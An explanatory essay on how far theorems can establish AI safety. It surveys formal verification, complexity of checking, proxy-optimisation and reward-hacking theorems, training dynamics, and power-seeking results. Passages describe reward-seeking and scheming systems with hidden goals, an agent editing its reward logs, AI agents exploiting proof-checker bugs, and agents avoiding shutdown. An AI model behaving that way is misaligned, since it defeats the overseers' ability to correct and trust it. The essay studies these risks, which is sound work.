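# How far theoretical computer science can establish whether advanced AI systems are safe

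## What it takes to prove something about an AI system

Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of which problems an algorithm can solve, how much time and memory a solution takes, and how far a weak machine can check the work of a stronger one. AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, has so far drawn little on this field. In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described progress in AI safety as "almost entirely empirical", meaning that researchers try things, see what works and chart the results. He reported a fear that methods supported only by experiment will fail when they are most needed, against a superintelligence, a system far more able than any human.

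A test shows how a system behaved on the inputs somebody tried. A theorem can cover every input, including those nobody has thought of, as long as its assumptions hold.

A theorem might show one of three things about a powerful AI system. It might show that the system would be dangerous, for example because any agent that pursues a certain kind of goal well enough will resist shutdown. It might show that the system would be safe, because a specified bad event cannot happen on any input. Or it might show that nobody can tell whether the system is safe, because every method of checking gives wrong answers on some systems or takes too long to be practical. One bad input is enough to show that a system can misbehave. A proof of safety has to cover every input, and a proof that nobody can tell has to cover every method of checking, including those not yet invented. Failing to prove one of these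 claims does not prove another, so a system that engineers cannot prove safe may still be safe.

### Four parts of an argument

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very long formula that turns an input, such as a text coded as numbers, into an output, such as the next word. The formula contains adjustable numbers called weights, which an algorithm sets during training. The algorithm runs the network on examples or practice tasks and repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction improves a score. For a system that acts, the rule that computes the score is the reward function, and the rule by which the system chooses its actions is its policy. A policy π assigns probability π(a | h) to each possible action a, given the history h of what the system has seen and done. Training pushes π towards a higher expected total reward. The reward function is not part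 of the finished network. An agent that earned reward for closing customer complaints has whatever habits closed complaints during training, and some of these may be unwanted.

Suppose a company connects a neural network to its customer database and mail server so that it can read records and send email. The company has one rule for this office agent, that no customer record may leave the company. An argument that the agent obeys the rule has four parts: a property, a mathematical model, a deduction and a correspondence assumption.

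The property is the rule in exact form. A safety property states that a named bad event never happens, or happens with at most a stated probability. The specification is the formal text that defines acceptable behaviour. A first attempt might forbid any email to an address outside the company from containing the text of any field of any record. An agent could satisfy this and still reveal every record by paraphrasing it or spelling it backwards. A stricter version compares two imaginary runs in which the agent gets the same instructions and incoming mail and makes the same random choices, but the records have different contents. Outsiders must receive exactly the same emails in both runs. This rules out paraphrases and codes, because an email that depended on a record would differ between the runs. But it also prevents the agent from telling a customer what that customer owes, which the company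 probably wanted it to do. The specification therefore needs exceptions, and each one requires a decision about who may learn what.

The mathematical model describes the agent and its surroundings. Suppose that in the model the agent can do only two things, open a record and send an email, that it starts with no knowledge of any record, and that information reaches outsiders only by email. Suppose also that the company's filter in front of the mail server blocks all the agent's mail to outside addresses once the agent has opened any record.

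Every email that reaches an outsider was sent before the agent opened its first record. Until then, the agent had seen nothing that depends on a record's contents, so it behaved identically in the two runs and sent the same emails. Outsiders therefore receive the same emails in both runs, as the property requires. The proof doesn't use the network's weights, and it holds for any policy, including a malicious one. Such a proof counts as formal verification when a computer checks every step.

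The correspondence assumption is that the model matches the real office. It fails if a colleague's internal address forwards mail to a private account, if the agent can also create calendar invitations that outsiders see, if somebody pastes a record into a chat with the agent, or if the agent's training texts included old records. In each case a record can get out while the proof remains valid, because the proof is only about the model. Whoever runs the mail server is most likely to notice the problem, though they may have no experience with proofs.

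Physics has a clear example of the same gap. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of fluid flow, can "blow up", meaning that speeds grow without limit in a finite time. Smithsonian Magazine pointed out that no real fluid can do this, because the equations treat a fluid as continuous and real fluids consist of molecules. The equations are still accurate enough for engineers to use in designing aircraft, but finding where they stop being accurate requires knowledge of molecules, which the equations leave out.

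Arguments for danger and for impossibility have the same four parts, but generous assumptions affect them differently. An assumption that makes the designer's task easier weakens a safety guarantee, because real conditions may be harder, but it strengthens an impossibility result, because a task that is impossible under easy conditions is also impossible under hard ones. Nayebi (2025) uses generous assumptions to prove impossibility in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, looking for "no-gos and complexity barriers in best-case settings".

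### How hard checking is

The filter proof covers one arrangement. A general verifier would take any agent and any specification and decide whether the agent meets it. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system, and complete if it certifies every safe one. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A verifier that rejects everything is sound. A test on ten thousand sample inboxes is complete but unsound, because every safe agent passes, but so does an agent that leaks only on some other inbox. A verifier that certifies only agents behind the filter is sound, but it rejects many harmless agents that read a customer's file and then write to that customer. For programs with unlimited memory, the general question is undecidable, meaning no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

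Even where a perfect checker exists, it may be too slow to use. Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how the time or memory needed to answer them grows with the input. The class P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Whether the agent leaks a record in reply to a given inbox is in P, because running the network on that inbox gives the answer. The class NP contains the questions for which a "yes" has a short certificate that can be checked quickly. Whether some inbox of at most a given length makes the agent leak is in NP, because the inbox itself serves as the certificate. Finding such an inbox may require searching through a number of candidates that doubles with every added bit.

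For questions in coNP, a "no" answer has a short certificate. An example is whether the agent avoids leaking the records on every inbox of that length. A single inbox that causes a leak refutes the claim, but nobody knows of a short certificate that would confirm it in general. PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. One such question is whether the agent, running for years with n bits of memory, could ever reach a state in which it leaks the records. The agent has up to 2ⁿ states, and the shortest path to a leak may be too long to write down.

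A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Aaronson gives the example of deciding whether any input makes a given neural network output 1. Unless P equals NP, which few complexity theorists believe, no fast algorithm does this correctly for every network.

NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so it concerns the hardest networks anyone could construct and may have little bearing on the ones companies train. Delivery firms plan good routes every day, although the general routing problem is NP-hard. The worst case matters more when someone is looking for it. An outsider trying to trick the office agent will pick the worst inbox on purpose, which ordinary customers won't do. Geoffrey Irving gave a keynote in October 2025 as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Its write-up, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, applies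 this distinction to the whole of alignment, the task of making AI systems do what people intend. Alignment may be adversarial, a security problem, or navigational, a search for good "basins" of training behaviour, and nobody knows which. Worst-case theorems would matter much more if it is adversarial.

### Proofs found by machine

Deduction changed the most of the four parts in 2026. Many of the new proofs are in Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the research blog Computational Complexity, Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, and by September 2026 people no longer needed to write Lean themselves because AI could generate it.

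On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from an internal model. Aaronson reported the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that they include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean certificate. Roughly, the conjecture is that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once "can be extremely hard" even to approximate poorly (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic* (2026) reprints the exact statement from a talk by the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz. If some choice of values satisfies 99% of a system of equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = bᵢⱼ (mod p), where p is a large enough constant, it is NP-hard to find a choice that satisfies even 1%. It follows that for a range of optimisation problems, doing slightly better than a standard approximation method is also NP-hard.

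The same release contains a proof that L = BPL. L is the class of problems that algorithms can solve with memory that grows only logarithmically with the input's length. BPL is the class they can solve with the same amount of memory if they may also make random choices and occasionally err. This means that randomness does not let algorithms solve any more problems within that memory limit.

Neither theorem is about an AI system or makes one safer. They matter to safety because they show what machines can now prove and how much computing that takes. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, and by Aaronson's account the model solved about a tenth of some 4,000 open problems with one attempt at each. It did not prove P ≠ NP, so the claim that NP-hard problems are slow to solve still rests on an unproved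 assumption. Results without a Lean version were less secure. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes a warning in OpenAI's repository that some of these "could have issues". A sign error invalidated a partial result on the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry. A certified proof could still be hard to understand. Moshkovitz at first found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, but by the end of the month, after weeks of study with colleagues and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, she was lecturing on how the proof works.

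Some assumptions about computational hardness were refuted in October. The Exponential Time Hypothesis states that the time needed to solve 3SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of true-or-false conditions each involving three variables, must grow exponentially with the number of variables n. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced on 26 October that the hypothesis is false. Aaronson gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n), which is still impractical for large n but eventually smaller than exp(cn) for every constant c above zero. Earlier that month, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, with the crucial idea from an Anthropic model, had refuted two half-century-old conjectures about the time needed to solve other standard problems. Any safety guarantee that uses cryptographic methods also depends on hardness assumptions,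 and Aaronson has heard that AI companies are quietly investigating whether their models can break important cryptographic protocols.

When deduction is easy, the difficulty shifts to the property, the model and the correspondence assumption. If the office agent does leak records, no prover can show that it doesn't, though a strong one may find an inbox that triggers the leak. A proof is also useful only if its formal statement expresses the intended property. Writing about an earlier batch of ten OpenAI proofs, SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that Lean's yes-or-no verdict removes the need to trust the AI model, but a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of mathematics that AI has translated into Lean, likewise relies on people to verify that the formal statements match the informal ones. Suppose the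 office's specification defines "outside address" by a pattern with a typo, so that no address matches it. Then "no email to an outside address contains a record" is true of every agent, and Lean accepts the proof even if the agent leaks records. Unlike a famous open problem, the rule for an office agent has no community that has agreed for years on what it means.

Bugs in Lean itself are a smaller worry. One reader of the blog Computational Complexity had the impression that these bugs appear only in contrived, adversarial examples. Another replied that an unchecked swarm of AI agents might well find such a bug and exploit it. If the AI system that writes a safety proof is the same kind of system as the one whose safety is in doubt, we should plan for that possibility.

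### Calls for more theory

Some researchers want theory to do for AI what it did for encryption. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Goldwasser co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The founders hold that testing is crucial for finding failures but cannot establish that important classes of failure are absent. They point out that encryption schemes were once ad hoc, and people repeatedly broke and patched them. Then researchers defined security and built schemes that meet the definition under explicit mathematical assumptions.

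The main weakness of the analogy with cryptography is that a cryptographer can design a cipher to be easy to reason about, whereas a trained network is whatever training produces. RESI proposes specifying the safety properties in advance and designing the system around them. It accepts that whether companies adopt such designs will depend on how useful they are.

Irving, who has since co-founded the research organisation Resolution, has another reason for wanting theory. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026 that all the companies' evidence comes from systems that are not superintelligent, and that a mathematical model on paper is one of the few ways to study a superintelligent system before it exists. He said that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that AI systems could reliably help to supervise their own training as they grow stronger: "currently you absolutely cannot do that".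 The alignment team at UK AISI, Irving's former institute, starts from sketches of safety cases, which are written arguments that a given system is safe enough for a given use. The team looks for gaps in the sketches and tries to restate each gap as a well-defined problem for an existing field, such as theoretical computer science.

When researchers can state the property exactly, they can learn a lot from simple mathematics. Santosh Vempala, a professor at Georgia Tech, worked with Kalai on hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* explains that almost all tests of these models penalise "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. If both score 0 and a right answer scores 1, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing is better than saying "I don't know" whenever p is above zero.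 If a wrong answer scored −1 instead, the expected score would be p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and guessing would be better only when p is above one half. Vempala and his co-authors propose that tests state their scoring rule openly.

The properties that people care about most are harder to write down formally than "the answer is false". Aaronson, who teaches a course on alignment theory at the University of Texas at Austin, says that the subject has no textbook and no core of canonical, nontrivial theorems. OpenAI recruited him in 2022 partly to find out whether famous theorems about weak verifiers and powerful, untrustworthy provers could help people get the truth out of a superhuman AI. These theorems all require a formal statement for the verifier to check. Aaronson asks how to formalise "this AI will be nice and will do what I want", and he suspects that doing so is "90% of the problem".

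A company can avoid some of that difficulty by proving narrow properties, as with the customer records. But an agent that keeps every record inside the company may still delete the database or lie to the staff, and no one knows how many narrow rules would together amount to niceness. In practice, developers proceed without a definition. They train the network to raise a score that a computer can calculate, such as a prediction of how a human rater would judge an answer.

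## Theorems about optimising an imperfect objective

A proxy is a measurable objective that stands in for what people actually want. Goodhart's law, named after a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once somebody tries hard to raise it. If V(x) is the true value of an option x and P(x) is its score on the proxy, Goodhart's law becomes the claim that, past some point, choosing x to raise P lowers V. Whether that is true depends on V, P and the available options.

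Suppose the office agent has 100 hours of computing a week, and spends *a* hours replying to customers and *b* hours checking its replies. The true value to the company is √*a* + √*b*, so each further hour on either task adds less than the one before. The company can count replies but can't measure checking well, so it uses √*a* as the proxy.

| Hours replying (a) | Hours checking (b) | Proxy √a | True value √a + √b |
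|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 80 | 4.47 | 13.42 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 13.42 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Until the split is even, raising the proxy also raises the true value. Moving from 50/50 to 100/0 raises the proxy from 7.07 to 10 but cuts the true value from 14.14 to 10. A company that had only seen the agent increase its time spent replying from 0 to 50 hours would have thought √a was an excellent measure.

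Optimising some imperfect proxies still improves the true value, but by less than the scores rise. If P is V plus an unrelated random error, and V and the error follow bell curves of the same width, each extra point on P raises the expected V by half a point. An option that scores 4 points above average on P therefore has an expected true value 2 points above average. The office agent, by contrast, does damage because it takes the extra hours it spends replying from the time it would spend checking.

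### Objectives that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and people's utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and raises it step by step, converging on the highest feasible score. Each attribute has a minimum value.

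If the process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could reduce that attribute a little further, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, and score higher. The minimum may still be tolerable. In the table, checking falls to zero and the company still gets a value of 10.

The theorem needs a further condition to establish unlimited damage. To see why, suppose the agent can borrow, so that b can go below zero while a + b stays at 100. If the true value is simply a + b, borrowing does no harm, because the total remains 100. If the true value is instead −2^(−a/10) − 2^(−b/10), every ten units of debt double the loss, and no amount of a can make up for a large enough debt in b. The value is about −0.06 at 50/50, about −32 at 150/−50 and about −1,024 at 200/−100.

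The formal condition is that, for every level u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. No attribute can then increase or decrease without limit while utility stays above u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this condition holds if and only if optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually lowers utility to any given level, provided the floors are low enough. The proof that the condition implies this loss of utility is short. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy score among the feasible states with utility at least u. From that state, the robot can trade a little of an attribute the proxy omits for more of one it includes, and so reach a higher proxy score than any feasible state with utility at least u. A robot that keeps raising the proxy must therefore end up in states with utility below u.

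The paper's example is a system that ranks posts. Its designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the system maximises only revenue plus engagement as a proxy, and no attribute can go below zero, it ends with about 7.07 of each of those two and none of the others, for a utility of 14.14. Suppose the feed starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6.4 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 18.8. As the system optimises the proxy, utility rises at first, then falls below its starting value.

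The theorem assumes that the robot optimises completely and that nobody ever changes the proxy, but real training runs stop and companies revise their reward functions. The result also depends on whether people's values satisfy the compactness condition, for example whether faster replies can make up for any loss of customers' trust. People who deal with the customers can judge that better than a mathematician can.

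### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, dropped the assumptions about resources and diminishing returns. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, in any environment with finitely many states and actions. Let J₁(π) be the expected total true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) its expected total proxy reward. The two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains π and π′ with

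J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π then strictly raises the proxy and strictly lowers the true reward. The accuracy tests that Georgia Tech describes are hackable in this sense if a wrong answer does one point of harm. When a model is less than half sure of an answer, guessing raises its expected score but lowers the expected true reward.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy can also ignore small differences in value. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3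 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen.

These safe proxies stop being safe once the robot may act at random. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.1 and does nothing else scores 0.1, and a robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0, although their true values are 0.1 and 1.

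The main theorem generalises this. If the set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy close enough to it, then the only unhackable pairs are those in which the two reward functions rank all the policies identically or one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same total reward. The theorem applies to the set of all stochastic policies, those that may choose actions at random, because that set contains an open set. It still applies when only the policies that score well on the proxy are kept.

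The reason is geometric. A policy's expected total reward is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F^π(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and F^π(s, a) is how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. A policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, a reward function is a direction, and J measures how far the point lies along that direction. If two directions differ, some step goes forward along one and backward along the other. With a proxy of (1, 0) and a true reward of (1, 1), the step (1, −2) gains 1 on the proxy and loses 1 in truth. An open set always has room for a small step of this kind.

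With only finitely many policies, we can tilt the direction of the true reward function slightly without changing how it ranks them. If we keep tilting, two policies tie at some angle. The reward function at that angle is a proxy that differs from the true reward but never reverses its ranking of any two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected statement of this theorem, which requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. If they did, a tie between two distinct points would make all the policies tie, and the proxy would be trivial. The paper also extends the theory to agents that plan with a world model, a mathematical description of how their actions affect their surroundings. Such an agent can find plans that work in the model only because the model is wrong. The impossibility theorem has a counterpart for these agents, but the guarantee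 that finite sets contain useful exceptions does not.

It is not obvious which of these theorems applies to a real neural network. A language model with a trillion weights can vary its behaviour in at most a trillion independent directions, but it might receive far more than a trillion different texts. Its possible policies therefore contain no open set, and strictly speaking the impossibility theorem does not cover it. Weights of limited precision also allow only finitely many policies, so the more hopeful theorem applies. But that theorem constructs its safe proxy by tilting the true reward function, and designers who could write down the true reward function would not need a proxy.

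### From a possible loss to an actual one

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites Skalse and colleagues in arguing that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions. The theorem is relevant to that argument because it removes one simple route to a guarantee. It would not support the stronger claim that training on a proxy will do harm, because a single pair of policies ranked in reverse makes a proxy hackable, even if the loss is tiny and no training run would ever come near either policy. Skalse and colleagues say themselves that their conservative definitions weaken the conclusion.

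The loss must be small if the proxy total is close to the true total for every policy. Suppose the two never differ by more than δ. Then the policy with the highest proxy total has a true total at most 2δ below that of the best available policy, because the proxy total can be up to δ too high for the first policy and up to δ too low for the second. A hackable proxy can still meet this condition with a very small δ.

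A small error in the reward can nevertheless lose everything of value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies an agent that passes through an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means, on the way to a terminal goal, which is what people want. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose, for illustration, that the terminal goal gives a reward of 100 once every 10,000 steps, an average of 0.01 per step. If the proxy gives 0.02 per step for staying at the instrumental goal, the agent maximises the proxy by staying there for ever, and it never reaches the terminal goal. The proxy's error is only 0.02 per step, and the loss of 0.01 per step is well within the 2δ bound, but that loss is all the true reward that was available. Human raters could easily make this mistake by rewarding a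 step because it looks promising. They would be scoring how much future reward the step makes possible, and training would treat that score as reward in its own right.

Whether training reaches a harmful policy depends on the path the training algorithm takes. Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about this path, because the behaviour of large reinforcement learning runs is poorly understood. Researchers therefore have to study the path through experiments. In several of these, the true reward rose at first and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

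### Guarantees from optimising less

If the trouble comes from optimising the proxy too hard, one answer is to optimise it less. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016 as a precise way to do this. It starts from a base distribution, which is a random way of choosing actions that people already trust, such as an imitation of human employees. Whereas a maximiser takes the action with the highest proxy score, a quantilizer with parameter q picks at random, in proportion to the base distribution, from the best-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of that distribution. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. For any cost that is never negative, the expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times what it was under the base distribution, whatever the proxy. If employees cause a disaster once in a million tasks and q is 0.01, the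 quantilizer causes one at most once in ten thousand.

Suppose the base distribution in the budget example gives every split equal probability and q is 0.1. The quantilizer then picks a at random between 90 and 100. The average true value is about 11.85, which is better than the maximiser's 10 but worse than the 13.33 from a random split. The guarantee limits harm but does not ensure any benefit. It also weakens quickly over repeated decisions. An agent that quantilises each decision separately with q = 0.01 can make a bad sequence of three decisions a million times more likely. To avoid this, it would have to quantilise whole plans.

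Early stopping instead limits the path that optimisation takes. In 2023, Jacek Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule for reinforcement learning from the angle between reward functions. If the direction of the true reward is known to be within an angle θ of the proxy's, any policy change at less than 90° − θ to the proxy direction must raise the true reward. Training should stop when no such change is left. A similar rule works for the office agent. Moving an hour from checking to replying is always at 45° to the direction in which the proxy rises. The angle between that direction and the one in which the true value rises is less than 45° while a is below 50 and exactly 45° at 50/50, so the rule stops at the best split. A designer who knew only an upper limit for θ would have to stop sooner and lose some of the gain.

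Developers who train language models on human ratings already limit optimisation more loosely, usually by subtracting a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from a reference policy's. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead recommends penalising changes in how often the agent visits each situation, because small changes in action probabilities can greatly change which situations it reaches. For example, an agent with a 1% chance at each step of opening a forbidden file will almost certainly have opened it after 500 steps. The recommended measure is the chi-squared divergence, χ². For each situation, the ratio of the new policy's visits to the reference policy's is reduced by 1 and squared. χ² is the average of these squares, weighted by how often the reference policy visits each situation.

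A short calculation shows what this buys. Let r, above zero, be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and measure gains over that policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5, but a proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any. The further the policy moves from the reference, the larger the proxy gain needed to guarantee any true gain.

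Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell would rather change the objective. In one version of their model, the human checks the current state at regular intervals and gives the robot a new proxy. With the office agent, the human would only need to see which task has fewer hours and reward that one for a while, because an hour is always worth more to the neglected task. They proved that regular updates can produce value even under adversarial assumptions about how the robot optimises. In another version, the reward function refers to the full state, so that the robot can avoid disturbing what the proxy omits. If all the omitted attributes stay unchanged and the others rise, utility must rise. But the robot would need some way to detect changes in things its designers could not list.

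Each guarantee shifts the difficulty to knowing something else: the safety of the base distribution, the angle θ, the correlation r, or the current state of everything that matters. For customer mail, a company could estimate some of these from its own records. For an AI system that does research beyond human ability, nobody has a trusted base distribution, and staying close to human behaviour would keep the system from doing that research.

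### Which habits training spreads

None of these theorems shows that a trained system pursues its reward, since many different internal habits can lead to high reward. *Physics of RL*, a blog post about a toy model of training, describes one extreme, a system that memorises a table of good actions for every training environment and never represents reward. The other extreme is a reward-seeker, which habitually reasons about how its work will be graded and acts accordingly. The two could behave identically in training and differently afterwards.

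The standard replicator equation from evolutionary biology is a starting point for predicting which traits become common. If p is the share of attempts in which a system shows a trait, and r₁ and r₀ are the average rewards with and without it, then p changes at the rate p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀). A trait that starts in 1% of attempts and earns an average reward of 0.7, compared with 0.6 without it, reaches half of all attempts after about 46 units of time.

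*Physics of RL* adds learning to an equation of this type. The system can get better at a task with or without thinking about reward, and either way it can eventually reach a perfect score. Reward-seeking spreads if it starts with an advantage and the task-specific skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if the system learns to use reward-seeking faster. Practice in one environment also helps in others, especially similar ones. In simulations where reward-seeking helped on average and carried over at least as well as task-specific skills, adding environments made it more likely to win out. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed. The post acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, including that skill gained without thinking about reward doesn't help when the system does think about it.

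In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at the safety lab Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research made such arguments more measurable. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked it against actual reinforcement learning runs. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. This is plausible because a million practice attempts spread over ten environments give each task-specific trick 100,000 attempts in which to develop. With 10,000 environments, each trick gets only 100 attempts, while a strategy that works everywhere can still benefit from the full million.

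Such a strategy may be harmless. Arithmetic is also useful in many environments, as a reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out, and so is reading the instructions carefully. Success in training doesn't reveal a system's motive either. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a system that cares only about the reward figure in its log files. Training reinforces this motive if passing the test cases is the system's best way to raise the figure. But if the system can edit the log directly, it doesn't need to pass the tests, and training no longer reinforces the motive.

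Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* applies similar reasoning to schemers, systems that seek reward only as a means to some hidden long-term goal. A schemer needs an extra step of reasoning to connect reward to that goal, and if training never makes use of the step, it might disappear and leave a plain reward-seeker. This argument is informal, and the evidence on reward-seeking itself is mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) could not reproduce in the open model Olmo 3 an effect that Apollo and OpenAI had measured. The mathematics of selection also applies to any other pattern that is rewarded in enough environments, and *Physics of RL* mentions the pursuit of power as a means to other ends.

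## Theorems about power-seeking

An agent whose goal is to answer customers' mail cannot do so once somebody has switched it off, and the same is true of an agent with almost any other goal. Omohundro (2007) generalized from such observations in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, keep themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

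In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the underlying idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because these help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Sceptics replied that this projects human instincts onto machines. The dispute was hard to settle in words because it depends on how many goals the "wide range" includes.

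### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced the wide range with a count. They worked with Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. Such a process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule T(s, a) that gives the probability of each next state after action a in state s. The next state depends only on the present state and action, and the agent can see which state it is in. A reward function R gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects

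R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

An optimal policy makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible.

An agent can take one of two actions. One shuts it down forever. The other takes it into a corridor, from which it can enter any of three rooms and stay there forever. If the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, only the reward of the end state matters. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end states. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18, so continuing is best in three quarters of the assignments. With 999 rooms, continuing would be best in 99.9% of assignments.

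The general proof swaps rewards between states. If an assignment makes shutdown best, exchanging shutdown's reward with that of room 1 makes continuing best. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so at least as many assignments favour continuing as favour shutdown. The same argument works whenever the futures available after one choice contain a copy of those available after another, up to a relabelling of states. Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. In their theorems, "most reward functions" means at least half of every orbit, leaving ties aside.

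The result depends on how much the agent values future rewards. An agent with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead, so it compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for standing in the corridor. Under random rewards, shutdown has the higher reward half the time. The paper's main result on shutdown therefore concerns agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. If there are enough alternatives, such agents tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay for ever. This applies to idling in the centre of a room as much as to shutdown, but a robot can pass through the centre of a room and leave again, whereas it has to avoid shutdown altogether. In Pac-Man, if a ghost is about to kill the player on the left, going right is better under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's actual score.

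The paper also defines power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the highest total reward the agent can expect starting from state s, and E averages over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. For a fully patient agent, the corridor has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

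An action that leads to more POWER is not always the one most goals favour. In the post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner softened an early claim because one of the links he had shown between POWER and what most goals favour was "a bit tautological". His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a case in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the second is optimal twice as often. This can happen when the first action gives access to three end states and the second reaches two of them sooner. The second is then better whenever one of its two end states is the best of the three.

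### Agents that are not optimal

No trained system acts optimally in a complicated world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement of optimality and assumes only that people can redirect the agent. The agent can be any procedure that takes a setting θ, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for every setting that makes it choose A, there are n rearrangements of that setting that make it choose B, with no two rearranged settings the same. Then in every orbit, at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. At the fork, the reward for shutdown can be swapped with the reward for any of three rooms, so n is 3 and the theorem gives the same three quarters as before.

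The theorem does not require the agent to choose well. An agent that always picks the end state with the lowest reward also continues in three quarters of the assignments, because shutdown has the lowest reward in only a quarter of them. The theorem does not cover an agent that shuts down regardless of the rewards, because that agent is not retargetable.

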